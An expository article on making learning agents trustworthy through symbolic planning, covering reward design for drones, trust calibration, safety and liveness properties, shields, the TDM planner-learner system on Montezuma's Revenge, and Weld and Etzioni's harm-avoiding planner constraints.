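# Trustworthy Interactive Decision-Making: How Symbolic Planning Can Bound the Behaviour of Learning Agents

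## What it means for a learning agent to be trustworthy

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions, observes the results and uses them to change its future choices. Most such programs use reinforcement learning, in which the designer gives outcomes a numerical reward and the program searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total. Research on trustworthy decision-making examines what justifies leaving decisions to such a program. One line of that research gives the agent an explicit model of the task in human-readable symbols, and uses a planner, a proof or a computed filter to determine which actions the agent may take. The terms used in this research come partly from proofs about computer programs and partly from the psychology of automation.

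### A drone that learns by trial

The central idea of reinforcement learning is to specify what an agent should want while leaving open how it should behave (Ding, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A delivery drone, for example, should want to get a parcel from a depot to a customer. Rewards for drones take a fairly standard form. *E2E-Fly* (2026), a training system for four-rotor drones, gives a reward for each target the drone reaches, a penalty for a crash, and a further penalty that grows with the speed at which the drone approaches an obstacle.

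The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, the state must include anything that matters for the future, such as the battery charge. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, given the current state or the history so far. The return is the discounted total reward over a run, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, and the agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected return.

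A toy version of the drone's task has three states (depot, customer, crashed) and two actions at the depot. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points, each minute in the air deducts 1, a crash deducts 100, and γ is 1. The long route takes five minutes and never fails, for a return of 5. The short route runs under a power line, takes two minutes and ends in a crash with probability 0.02. Its return is 8 without a crash and −102 with one, so its expected return is 0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 102 = 5.8. The optimal policy therefore takes the short route and crashes on one flight in fifty. The drone has learned correctly, because this policy maximises the expected return.

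The designer can raise the penalty for crashing. With a crash penalty of C and a crash probability of p, the short route has an expected return of 8 − p(10 + C), so it beats the long one whenever p is below 3/(10 + C). With a penalty of 100, the drone accepts any crash risk under 2.7 per cent, and a penalty of 1,000 lowers the threshold to about 0.3 per cent. No finite penalty lowers it to zero, so the optimal policy still risks a crash whenever the time saved is worth more than the expected loss from crashing.

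This arithmetic also assumes that the drone knows p, but at the start it has to learn p by flying. A common scheme picks a random action with some small probability and the apparently best action otherwise, and a random action near a power line is dangerous. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately flew a real drone into objects 11,500 times to collect examples of what to avoid, though their system learned from labelled flights rather than from reward. Most training now takes place in simulation, where collisions do no physical damage and designers may allow them on purpose. *SIGN* (2025), a method for steering drones towards a place shown in a photograph, did not enforce safety during training because doing so would have hindered exploration in narrow indoor spaces. It added a separate safety module for the real flights.

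Habits that an agent acquires in training can persist after training ends. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to reach moving targets among obstacles, using the popular algorithm PPO with penalties for collisions and near misses. The policy gave up safety for a higher return, and training became unstable when the researchers increased the penalties. They acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped. On a squatting task for a humanoid robot, a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their own safer method, but the right penalty weight varied considerably between tasks, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand.

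*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports a harder test, in which a simulated quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop whose top lies at 3.5 metres, under a ceiling of 3 metres, so the reward for following the loop conflicts with the safety rule. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test flights per run. Raising the penalty for breaking the ceiling from low to high increased the share of safe flights from 47.3 to 99.9 per cent. Two algorithms that replace the penalty with a limit on average violation reached only 58.6 and 70.0 per cent. Even when enforced correctly, such a limit can allow long violations, because an average of one second per flight above the ceiling could mean that one flight in a hundred spends 100 seconds there.

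### Trust and trustworthiness

*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Two customers can watch the same drone land and trust it to different degrees, but its trustworthiness is a fact about the drone and doesn't depend on their opinions.

In the standard account, from *Trust in automation*, a review of how people use automatic systems, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They define reliance as the behaviour of handing the task over. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because an operator may trust an autopilot and still lack the time to switch it on. Later experiments support this distinction. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice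 from AI systems in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people accept the advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong, which is what relying on it appropriately means.

People misuse a system when they trust it to do more than it can. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. When people trust a system too little, they leave a useful tool unused, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Calibrated trust matches the system's capability. Lee and See also wanted trust to be specific, so that a user can trust one function of a machine without trusting another equally, and to change with the machine's circumstances.

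Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". A friendly voice or a polished display can raise trust without making the machine more reliable, so a survey of satisfied users is weak evidence that the drone is reliable. They also thought a simpler, less capable algorithm might sometimes serve better than the one that performs best, which may be so complex that nobody can judge when to rely on it.

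### Success, understanding and limits on harm

Trustworthiness in a learning agent could mean reliable success, understandable behaviour or a guaranteed limit on harm. Lee and See sorted the information on which people base trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Reliable success, the most obvious candidate, belongs with performance, and understandable behaviour belongs with process. A guaranteed limit on harm, which comes from program verification, has no exact counterpart in their scheme and is quite separable from the other two.

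Reliable success is the easiest to measure. *TDM* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) computes a "trust score" from how often an agent's learned skills succeed. Despite its name, the score measures the agent's record, not anyone's attitude towards the agent. Even after 10,000 independent test flights without a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, and the flights provide no evidence about weather that the tests left out. Similarly, 99.9 per cent of the high-penalty quadrotor's flights were safe and its worst excursion above the ceiling was 4 millimetres, but nothing in its construction ruled out a larger one.

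An agent can also be easy to understand and bad at its job. The plan "take off, fly under the power line, land at the customer's door" is clear even if it carries a one-in-fifty chance of a crash. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability can even lead people to trust unreliable agents, so they pair readable plans with a measure of how well the agent carries them out.

An agent can obey a strict limit on harm and still do its job very poorly, as a drone would if it never left the depot. One method that Yun and colleagues tested filters every command using a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive inside the safe region. The filter keeps this value from falling too fast near the edge. Every flight with this method stayed below the ceiling. But the filter could correct the drone only through its thrust, not by turning it, and the drone was typically 3.71 metres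 from its intended path, a loop 3 metres across.

The method that Yun and colleagues propose does much better, with every flight safe and a typical error of 0.59 metres. At each moment, it simulates a backup manoeuvre and permits a command only if that manoeuvre would still bring the drone to a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. If the task network proposes a command that isn't permitted, the method substitutes the nearest one that is. The drone then succeeds at its task and the harm it can do is limited, but its networks are as opaque as before. When the researchers removed the filtering layer after training, the share of safe flights fell to zero, because the task network had learned to fly well with the layer in place without learning to stay below the ceiling.

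Separating the limit from the learning also allows the limit to hold from the first training flight. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) describes a multirotor drone that learns by switching among a fixed set of controllers, all proven to keep the vehicle within bounds. The reward contains no safety penalty. The drone still explores at random, but only among these controllers, so a bad choice can worsen its performance without taking it out of bounds.

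### Writing the task down in symbols

A limit on harm needs a statement of what counts as harm, and the statement needs a vocabulary. Symbolic planning, an older branch of AI, supplies one. It represents a situation as a list of facts, such as `at(depot)` or `carrying(parcel)`, and describes each action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold before it) and its effects (the facts it makes true or false). Zhang and Sridharan, in *Knowledge-based Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, illustrate the format with a robot that stacks blocks: to put X on Y the robot must be holding X and the top of Y must be clear, and afterwards X is on Y, the robot no longer holds X, and Y is no longer clear. The drone's release action looks like this in the same format:

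```
release(P, X)
  preconditions:  carrying(P), at(X), landed
  makes true:     delivered(P, X)
  makes false:    carrying(P)
```

Any fact that the action does not mention stays the same. Given such descriptions, a starting list of facts and a goal such as `delivered(parcel, customer)`, a planner searches for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken. It might return a plan to take off, fly to the customer, land and release the parcel. It cannot return a plan that drops the parcel in mid-air, because `landed` would be false at that point. Lyu and colleagues use a related language in which the designer writes causal laws, for instance that an action *causes* a fact under certain conditions or is *nonexecutable* under others.

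The main appeal of such a description is that a person can read and correct it line by line. But in its basic form, it assumes that an action always has its stated effect, whereas a real landing sometimes fails. An MDP represents possible failures with probabilities. The symbols also need grounding, a link between `landed` and the sensor readings that make it true. Lyu and colleagues assume that human experts provide the symbolic structure and that a grounding function is available.

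Preconditions govern single actions, so rules about whole sequences of events need temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Its formulas describe a run, which is the sequence of states that the agent and its environment pass through, and they mostly use four operators.

| Operator | Meaning | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| always *p* | *p* holds at every step from now on | always (altitude is below 120 metres) |
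| eventually *p* | *p* holds now or at some later step | eventually (the parcel is at the customer's door) |
| next *p* | *p* holds at the following step | if the battery is low now, next (the drone is heading home) |
| *p* until *q* | *q* holds at some step, and *p* holds at every step before it | (the gripper is closed) until (the drone has landed) |

A formula can combine these operators, as in "Always (if a customer places an order, then eventually the parcel arrives)", which covers every order. A set of such formulas can serve as a specification, a formal statement of which sequences of events are allowed.

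### Safety and liveness

Specifications contain two different kinds of demand, and the difference determines what a filter on actions can enforce. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the definitions of both that computer scientists still use. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state) and a property as a set of runs. A program has the property if all its possible runs are in the set.

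A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run in P. For example, "always below 120 metres" is a safety property because once a run reaches 121 metres, nothing that happens later can make it satisfy the property.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A property P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued so that the whole run satisfies P. "The parcel eventually arrives" is an example. After a week of waiting, the parcel may still come tomorrow, so no finite stretch of behaviour alone proves a violation.

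A rule's wording can mislead readers about whether it is a safety or a liveness property. "The parcel arrives within thirty minutes" is a safety property, even though it sounds like a demand for something good, because anyone can see at minute thirty-one that the drone has failed. The rule about every order is a liveness property, even though it begins with "always". "Until" combines a safety property, that the gripper does not open before landing, with a liveness property, that the drone eventually lands.

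Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits into a safety property and a liveness property, both of which a run must satisfy. In their proof, the safety part of a property P contains every run that never reaches a point from which no continuation lies in P. The liveness part contains every run in P and every run that violates the safety part, so only the runs in P satisfy both. The second part is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation that satisfies it. The beginning either has a continuation in P or has already violated the safety part, in which case any continuation will do.

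A drone that stays in the depot satisfies every safety rule, such as "never collide", and fails only on liveness, the requirement that it eventually do its task. A shield removes or replaces an agent's unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. It can enforce safety rules because a violation happens at a specific moment, and the shield can step in just before it. If a task has no deadline, the agent can put it off forever without there being a moment of violation for a shield to prevent.

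### The conditional form of a guarantee

A guarantee about a learning agent is a claim about all its runs, and nobody can observe all of them. Researchers therefore prove the claim for a model and carry it over to the world on stated conditions. One can write the argument as a chain in which each set of runs lies inside the following one:

real runs, as the sensors report them ⊆ runs of the model ⊆ runs the specification allows ⊆ runs people would accept

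Proof or computation establishes only the middle link. The other links are assumptions, so guarantees of this kind are conditional. If the specification expresses what people want, the model covers what can happen, and the agent's software reads the symbols correctly, then no run violates the specification, or at most a stated share of runs does. An error in the specification does not make the guarantee false, but it means that the agent is following the wrong rules.

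The model can be much simpler than the world, as long as it allows for at least everything that can actually happen. Engineers call such a model an abstraction. One that allows for gusts of up to 15 metres per second is adequate on a day with gusts of 10, but not in a storm with gusts of 20. Allowing for more conditions reduces permissiveness, the share of the agent's safe behaviour that a shield leaves untouched, because a drone that must be ready for strong gusts has to avoid gaps it could have flown through on a calm day.

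Faulty grounding can make an agent act unsafely without breaking any rules. Suppose a drone's software sets `landed` to true when a contact switch under the drone closes, and a loose strap presses the switch at 30 metres. The preconditions of `release` now hold, so the drone drops the parcel from that height while fully complying with its specification.

The quadrotor under the ceiling shows how these conditions appear in a real theorem. Yun and colleagues prove that the drone stays below 3 metres with any task network, trained or untrained. They assume that the equations of motion are known and deterministic, that each flight starts in a state from which the backup manoeuvre works, and that the filter checks its conditions often enough. The specification covers only the ceiling. To add two side walls, the researchers had to redesign the small safe region and retrain the networks. Lee and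 See's point about specific trust applies here, because a user of the first version had good reason to trust the drone to stay below the ceiling but not to avoid walls.

When accidents depend on chance, the safety guarantee becomes a probability. Mestres and colleagues write it as Pr(s₀, …, s_T are all safe) ≥ 1 − δ, where s_t is the state at step t, T is the last step of the run, and δ is the highest allowed probability that a run includes an unsafe state. The bound applies to the whole run, not to each step. The number of violations it allows grows with the number of runs. If δ is 0.001 and each delivery is a run, a fleet that makes 1,000 deliveries a day can average one unsafe delivery a day and still meet the guarantee.

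Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy stays close to its safety limit throughout training, given enough simulated flights for each update and small enough steps. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet some of these assumptions, and the proved bounds are loose compared with the safety that the robots achieved. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the drone's low violation rate, which is a test result with the limits of any test result.

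## A planner that schedules learned skills: the Trustworthy Decision-Making system

In Trustworthy Decision-Making (TDM), a system Lyu and colleagues published in 2021, a symbolic planner chooses the order of an agent's tasks and neural networks learn how to carry out each one. They wanted people to be able to read what the agent was doing, at least at the level of whole tasks. They also gave every plan a trust score based on how reliably the agent completed each task in it.

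The system's hardest test was the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game. The player climbs down some ladders, gets past a skull, picks up a key, climbs back and opens a door. Even a perfect player needs more than 200 joystick actions, and the game gives no points before the key. A standard deep learning agent often scores zero because it rarely earns a reward by chance.

TDM had two predecessors. *PEORL* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2018) connected a planner to a learner on small grids, where a table can hold a value for every state. *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the lower-level tables with deep networks that learn from screen images. TDM keeps SDRL's equations almost unchanged, and its trust score for a plan is the measure SDRL called "plan quality".

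### From a plan to a set of skills

The designer begins by describing the task in BC, an action language made up of causal laws. PEORL's test grid, for example, has a door that the agent must activate and then push. In simplified form, the laws for the door look like this:

```
activate    causes dooractive   if at(door)
push        causes dooropen     if at(door), dooractive
move(east)  nonexecutable       if at(door), not dooropen
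dooropen    inertial
```

The last law means that an open door stays open unless some action closes it. In TDM the planner is Clingo, a program that solves logic problems. For an agent one square west of the door, the plan is to move east, activate the door, push it and move east again.

This plan gives the order of the steps but not how hard to push. In PEORL's grid, the force is a number from 0 to 60, and only values from 20 up to 40 open the door. The causal laws don't mention force, so the agent has to learn it by trial.

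TDM divides the work the same way in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but leaves much more to learning. The researchers named six places in the room: the middle platform, the lower right ladder, the lower left ladder, the left side of the skull, the key and the right door. A symbolic state records where the character is and whether it has the key. The system also needs a grounding function, which takes a symbolic state and a screen image and returns true if they match.

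Each step of a plan leads from one symbolic state, s, to another, s′. The system turns each step into an option, which is a subtask with a start set, an end condition and a policy. The start set contains every image that matches s, and the end condition holds for every image that matches s′. The policy chooses joystick actions in between.

A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each available action, learns the policy. It receives a reward of +1 when the character completes the subtask and −1 when the character loses a life. The network therefore has a nearby target, such as the foot of a ladder, even when the game gives no reward for reaching it.

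Planning and learning then alternate:

1. Clingo looks for a plan with a higher score than the previous one.
2. For each subtask in the plan, the network acts until the end condition holds or it runs out of steps, and it trains on the results.
3. An evaluator updates the value of each subtask from its recent record.
4. The system adds the new values to the planner's description as facts, and makes the score of the plan it has just tried the new score to beat.

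The loop stops when Clingo cannot find a better plan. Subtasks the agent has never tried start with a very high value, which favours plans that include them. In PEORL, a plan also had to reach a goal the designer had stated. SDRL and TDM drop that requirement, so the planner's only goal is a higher score.

### The trust score

The evaluator first computes ε, the share of the last 100 episodes in which the agent completed the subtask. It then assigns the subtask o, starting in state s, the value

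r_e(s, o) = −ψ if ε < 0.9, and r(s, o) if ε ≥ 0.9.

Here ψ is a large penalty and r(s, o) is the reward that the subtask earns from the environment. Lyu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.9 because it worked well in their experiments.

These values feed into R-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that aims for a high average reward rather than a high discounted total. It keeps two numbers for each subtask: R(s, o), its value relative to the average, and ρ(s, o), which the researchers call its gain reward. Write M(s) for the highest R-value of any subtask available in s. When a subtask takes the agent from s to s′, the evaluator moves the two numbers part of the way towards these targets:

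R(s, o) → r_e(s, o) − ρ(s, o) + M(s′)

ρ(s, o) → r_e(s, o) + M(s′) − M(s)

The TDM paper prints M(s) instead of M(s′) in the first line, which appears to be a mistake because the proofs of its theorems need M(s′) and PEORL has it. A subtask's gain reward is the subtask's own value plus any improvement in the agent's position. A plan's trust score, which the papers also call its quality, is the sum of its subtasks' gain rewards.

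In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers set the penalty ψ to 100 and gave each reliably learned subtask a value of −10, so that shorter plans would score better. Suppose the planner compares two routes from the middle platform to the key. Both first go down to the lower right ladder. One then goes by the lower left ladder, and the other by the left side of the skull. Since the routes start and end in the same places, the changes in position cancel once learning has settled, and only the values r_e matter.

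| Route to the key | All three subtasks reliable | The subtask from the right ladder to the skull succeeds 85 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| By the lower left ladder | −10 − 10 − 10 = −30 | −10 − 10 − 10 = −30 |
| By the left side of the skull | −10 − 10 − 10 = −30 | −10 − 100 − 10 = −120 |

The routes tie as long as every subtask is reliable. When one subtask's reliability falls below the threshold, the planner abandons the route that contains it, even if the agent performs the other two subtasks perfectly.

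These settings can't be the whole calculation, because a plan to do nothing would score zero and beat both routes. The game's own rewards, 100 points for the key and 300 for the door, must also count, but Lyu and colleagues don't explain how they combine them with the −10. If these values are simply added, the full plan of seven subtasks scores 400 − 70 = 330. If the climb back to the platform then becomes unreliable, the plan still scores 400 − 60 − 100 = 240, far more than the 70 points for a reliable plan that stops at the key. On this reading, the planner would keep sending the character up a ladder it often fails to climb, because a finite penalty, like the drone's crash penalty, discourages failure but doesn't rule it out.

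The threshold also applies to each subtask separately. If seven subtasks each succeed nine times in ten, and their failures are independent, the whole plan succeeds only about 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷). Each estimated success rate is also rough, because 90 successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 82 to 95 per cent.

### Three experiments

All three test problems are small, and versions of them had already appeared in the PEORL and SDRL papers. The first is a taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi loses 1 point for each move and 10 for a pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place, and it can collect a coupon in one corner once for 10 points. Delivering the passenger earned 50 points at first, and the researchers lowered this by 5 after every 2,000 episodes, creating ten successive tasks.

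For the first seven tasks, the best policy is to collect the coupon and deliver the passenger. In the eighth, the delivery is worth only 15 points, too few to justify the trip, so the best policy is to collect the coupon and leave the passenger behind. TDM learned both policies, on average over ten runs. The baseline was Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action without a model of the task. It settled faster in the first task but often missed the best policy, and it didn't adapt when the best policy changed.

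Lyu and colleagues had run the same ten tasks to compare SDRL with PEORL. The PEORL agent kept delivering passengers after the eighth task because its designer had made delivery the goal. The researchers concluded that a fixed goal can restrict exploration unnecessarily. But a taxi company would presumably want its taxis to keep delivering passengers even if the reward had been set too low. The fixed goal protected the task against a badly chosen reward. The newer systems are more flexible but lack that protection.

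In the second experiment, Grid World, the agent has to cross a grid to the door described above. It loses 10 points for each failed attempt to work the door and 15 or 30 for hitting a bumper. The causal laws include neither the bumpers nor the right amount of force. TDM learned to avoid the bumpers and open the door reliably, and it learned faster and more steadily than Q-learning. A planner without learning kept choosing the shortest route and failed often at the door throughout.

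However, learning helps only when the description leaves out something important. In an earlier taxi test by Yang and colleagues, where every action worked as described and the shortest route was best, the planner without learning earned the highest and steadiest reward of all the agents, including PEORL.

The third experiment was the room in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers defined 13 subtasks between the six places, with the following results over ten runs:

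| Subtasks | Movement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | middle platform → lower right ladder → lower left ladder → key | in the final plan; the key earns 100 points |
| 4–7 | key → lower left ladder → lower right ladder → middle platform → right door | in the final plan; the door earns 300 points |
| 8 | lower right ladder → left side of the skull | reached a success ratio of 0.9, then fell to 0 |
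| 9 and 10 | left side of the skull → key; middle platform → door without the key | learned, but of no use in the best plan |
| 11–13 | lower right ladder → key; key → lower right ladder; lower right ladder → door | too difficult to learn |

The agent ended with a plan of seven subtasks, each with a success ratio of 100 per cent, and earned the maximum of 400 points. It had learned some subtasks long before it needed them. For instance, it learned to climb from the lower right ladder to the platform before it could fetch the key, and the planner later reused that subtask for the way back.

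In the SDRL paper, the agent found the plan for the key after about 0.5 million samples, or steps of experience, and settled on the full plan after about 1.5 million. The baseline, hierarchical DQN, also divides the game into subtasks, but it defines each one only by an object to reach. It could not reliably score 400 points after about 2.5 million samples.

This is good evidence that a planner can save a learning agent much trial and error, but weaker evidence for the scoring method, because the two systems also had different subtasks. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that TDM's subtasks were easier to learn, which partly explains its steadier results. They did not test the planner and the baseline with identical subtasks, or TDM without its trust score, so we can't tell how much the score contributed.

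On subtask 8, the network learned to reach the left side of the skull, met the threshold, and then lost the skill completely, which the researchers attribute to the instability of deep Q-networks. The evaluator detected the loss because it was still measuring. If someone had stopped training and measuring when the ratio reached 0.9, the score would not have shown that the skill was fragile.

### What the theorems assume

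Lyu and colleagues prove that, if the evaluator's R-learning converges, the loop ends if and only if an optimal plan exists. They also prove that, under the same condition, the plan it returns is optimal, meaning that no other plan has a higher sum of the values r_e.

The proofs are short. When R-learning has converged, its targets stop moving, so ρ(s, o) = r_e(s, o) + M(s′) − M(s) for every subtask. Adding this up along a plan, each M cancels against the next one, except at the two ends:

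trust score = sum of r_e + M(end) − M(start)

In a plan that loops back to its starting point, the two remaining terms also cancel. If such a loop had a positive sum of r_e, the planner could repeat it to raise the score without limit, so no plan would be best. Without such a loop, a best plan exists and the search ends. To compare two plans from the same start, the second proof assumes that no further subtask is available where a plan ends, so that M(end) drops out. A plan that stops at the key doesn't obviously meet this condition, because subtask 4 begins there.

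TDM's theorems make a larger assumption, that R-learning over options converges to the best result, without proving it. Yang and colleagues called this an open question in 2018. Mathematicians have since made progress on closely related algorithms. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that two methods for learning with options converge when their values are stored in a table. The proof covers tasks in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good. In *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) gave the first convergence rates, showing that the mean squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of iterations.

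These results are for Q-learning, not R-learning, but they cover a case similar to TDM's evaluator, which keeps a small table over a few symbolic states. Convergence proofs of this kind assume that the decision process stays the same while the agent learns. In TDM, the networks below the evaluator can change that process. The value of a subtask can drop from −10 to −100 because a network has forgotten a skill, as happened with subtask 8. The theorems therefore apply only after the networks have settled, and the paper does not show that they will.

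Even then, the plan is optimal only among those the symbols can express. If the quickest way to the key ran through a seventh place that nobody had named, the planner could not consider that route. An optimal plan may also be unsafe, because the theorems concern reward and reliability and don't rule out harmful runs unless the designer has already accounted for the harm in the reward.

### Readable plans, free actions

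The paper aims to make decisions more trustworthy by making them more interpretable, and it states this aim as an optimisation problem. The system should choose the plan Π with the highest average success ratio, subject to I(Π) > δ, where I measures how interpretable a plan is and δ is the lowest acceptable value. The paper leaves I to an "oracle" and never computes it. It explains that interpretability is qualitative and hard to treat as a numerical constraint, so the system relies on symbols to make every plan readable.

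This is a reasonable choice, but it means that the constraint has no effect in the algorithm. The algorithm also maximises a sum of gain rewards rather than an average success ratio, and uses the success ratio only as a threshold in those rewards. The authors describe subtasks that the agent can't complete as "un-interpretable" because they contribute to no plan. But a reader can easily understand "carry the key to the lower right ladder", even though the network never learned to do it.

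Lyu and colleagues rate TDM's explanations as strong and those of hierarchical DQN as weak. They made these ratings themselves, based on the form of the subtasks and the learning curves. They didn't ask users to predict the agent's behaviour or decide when to rely on it, and they list work with laypeople as future research. Their results therefore can't show whether trust scores give people the calibrated trust that Lee and See recommended.

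The final plan specifies that the character will go from the platform to the right ladder, then to the left ladder, then to the key, but it doesn't specify any joystick actions. The seven subtasks take more than 200 of these actions in total, about thirty each, and a neural network chooses every one. The character may jump towards the skull or fall from a ledge on the way without violating the plan, provided that it eventually arrives. During training, the planner limits only which subtasks the network practises.

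How much a planner can prevent depends on how finely its symbols divide the agent's behaviour. In PEORL's taxi grid, each planned action was a single move, pick-up or drop-off. The causal laws excluded driving into walls and picking up passengers where there were none, so the PEORL agent never did either, even while learning, and it never received the 10-point penalty for a wrong pick-up or drop-off. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the same method has symbols only for the start and end of each movement, so it doesn't protect the agent in between. A shield that checks every action, described in the next section, can provide that protection.

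### A planner that rejects harmful plans

Planning researchers had proposed a stricter use of symbols long before TDM. In *The First Law of Robotics*, a "call to arms", Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a planner could follow Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no backup.

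TDM could discourage such a plan only through a lower reward. Weld and Etzioni instead let the user declare conditions that no plan may disturb. The constraint `dont-disturb(C)` means that if C holds for an object at the start, it must still hold for that object after every action in the plan. This is a safety property in the sense introduced earlier. To protect the documents, C could be "f is a file or f is on the backup tape". Deleting a file that has no backup would make both parts false and break the constraint.

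Whenever the planner considers adding an action, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint. If an effect could break a constraint, the planner has four possible responses:

- *Disavow*: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new harm and can stay.
- *Confront*: the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, so the planner makes sure that the condition is false when the action takes place.
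- *Evade*: the planner adds steps that keep the constraint true despite the effect.
- *Refuse*: the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The planner can't disavow the effect of a command to delete `paper.tex`, because the file exists at the start. Deletion always removes the file, so there is no condition to confront. The planner can evade the harm by copying the file to tape first. If it can't, it must refuse to delete the file, and if it finds no other way to free the space, it leaves the user's order unfulfilled.

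For side effects that are merely untidy, Weld and Etzioni introduced a weaker constraint, `restore`, which lets the agent disturb a condition as long as it restores that condition by the end. For example, an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards. A `dont-disturb` constraint takes priority over the user's goal, and the goal takes priority over a `restore` constraint.

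The agent is responsible only for new violations. If one private file is already readable by everyone at the start, the agent doesn't have to fix it, but it may not expose any others. So `dont-disturb` constraints can never contradict one another, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. The checks are also fast, because the time to compare an effect with a constraint grows only in proportion to their length. A planner that weighs every harm against every benefit, by contrast, may have to examine all possible plans to find the best one.

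This approach takes little computation, but the planner can't make trade-offs. It would not delete one worthless file without a backup even if the full disk were about to stop a hospital's computers. Weld and Etzioni left open how to handle such cases without heavy computation. They also assumed that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action is indivisible and has predictable effects.

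One can't simply add these constraints to TDM, because they depend on actions being indivisible. A planner could reject any subtask whose stated effects break a constraint, but a learned subtask consists of many small actions whose effects nobody has stated. A planner enforcing a rule against touching the skull would compare only the start of the subtask with its end, so it would miss a jump into the skull halfway through. TDM's planner can cope with skills that sometimes fail, which Weld and Etzioni's planner can't, but it has no way to refuse a plan because of the harm it would do.

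### Who supplies the symbols

Both systems depend on people to write the symbols, which critics regard as the main weakness of the approach. A designer must choose the facts, describe the actions and connect the facts to the sensors. For one room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, Lyu and colleagues named six places and wrote software to find the character, the skull, the ladders and the platforms on the screen. Errors in connecting the facts to the sensors cause further problems, which a later section covers.

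In the SDRL paper, Lyu and colleagues argued that describing a task takes modest effort. Experts can describe it coarsely because learning fills in the details, and they can reuse general descriptions across many tasks by changing only the objects. For example, a taxi that carries passengers and a character that carries a key both involve movement, objects in the same place and the use of one object on another. Lyu and colleagues also expected computer vision to make recognising the objects relatively easy. Their experiments support the point about coarse descriptions, but the researchers did not measure how long the descriptions took to write, or try a second room.

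Barták (2026), in *On Trustworthy, Explainable, and Verifiable High-Level Autonomy via Hierarchical Planning*, acknowledges that the objection is serious. He argues that hierarchical planning, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones, can help make AI systems explainable and verifiable. But he calls obtaining the formal model the crucial problem of knowledge-based methods, and the ultimate goal of his research plan is to construct such models automatically.

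Other researchers have automated parts of the work. *Creativity of AI* (2021) presents a system that learns its action models and its skills, and tests it on the same room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar method with a language model. Its agent acts at random until some symbolic fact changes. The agent then records the facts before and after the change, and uses these records to infer what each action requires and achieves.

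The language model gives each learned skill a readable name. In an office simulation, for example, one skill takes the agent from having coffee to having delivered it, and the model labels this skill as going from the coffee to the office. The model also turns a user's request, such as a warning not to bump into plants or the printer, into rules that the system checks while the agent acts. The system learns how facts change, but Yao and colleagues supply the list of facts and the function that reads them from the environment. They also use a hand-written prompt to tell the model what each fact means.

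*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) uses symbolic rules in a way that tolerates mistakes. Rules such as "pick up the key if it matches the colour of the door" approximate what an agent has learned in small, easy grids, and they guide a deep Q-network in larger ones. They make some actions more likely during exploration and raise their estimated value afterwards. A confidence setting controls the strength of the rules' influence, which fades as training goes on. With imperfect rules, this worked better than an established method that turns a description of the task into extra rewards.

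Veronese and colleagues assume that the designer knows the basic facts and how to read them, though the list may be incomplete. They rightly note that this requires less knowledge than a full planning model. The rules speed up learning without limiting what the agent may do, and wrong rules are tolerable only because the agent is free to ignore them. A planner that used the same rules to forbid actions would need them to be correct, and would reproduce any bad habits of the agent they came from.

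Learned rules may also describe the agent inaccurately. Veronese (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, reports extracting readable rules from a simulated driving agent and using them in a planner that performed about as well as the agent. But similar performance doesn't prove that the two make the same decisions. Veronese notes that the field lacks principled ways to measure how faithfully symbolic rules match a neural policy, and proposes comparing their agreement, coverage and consistency across states.

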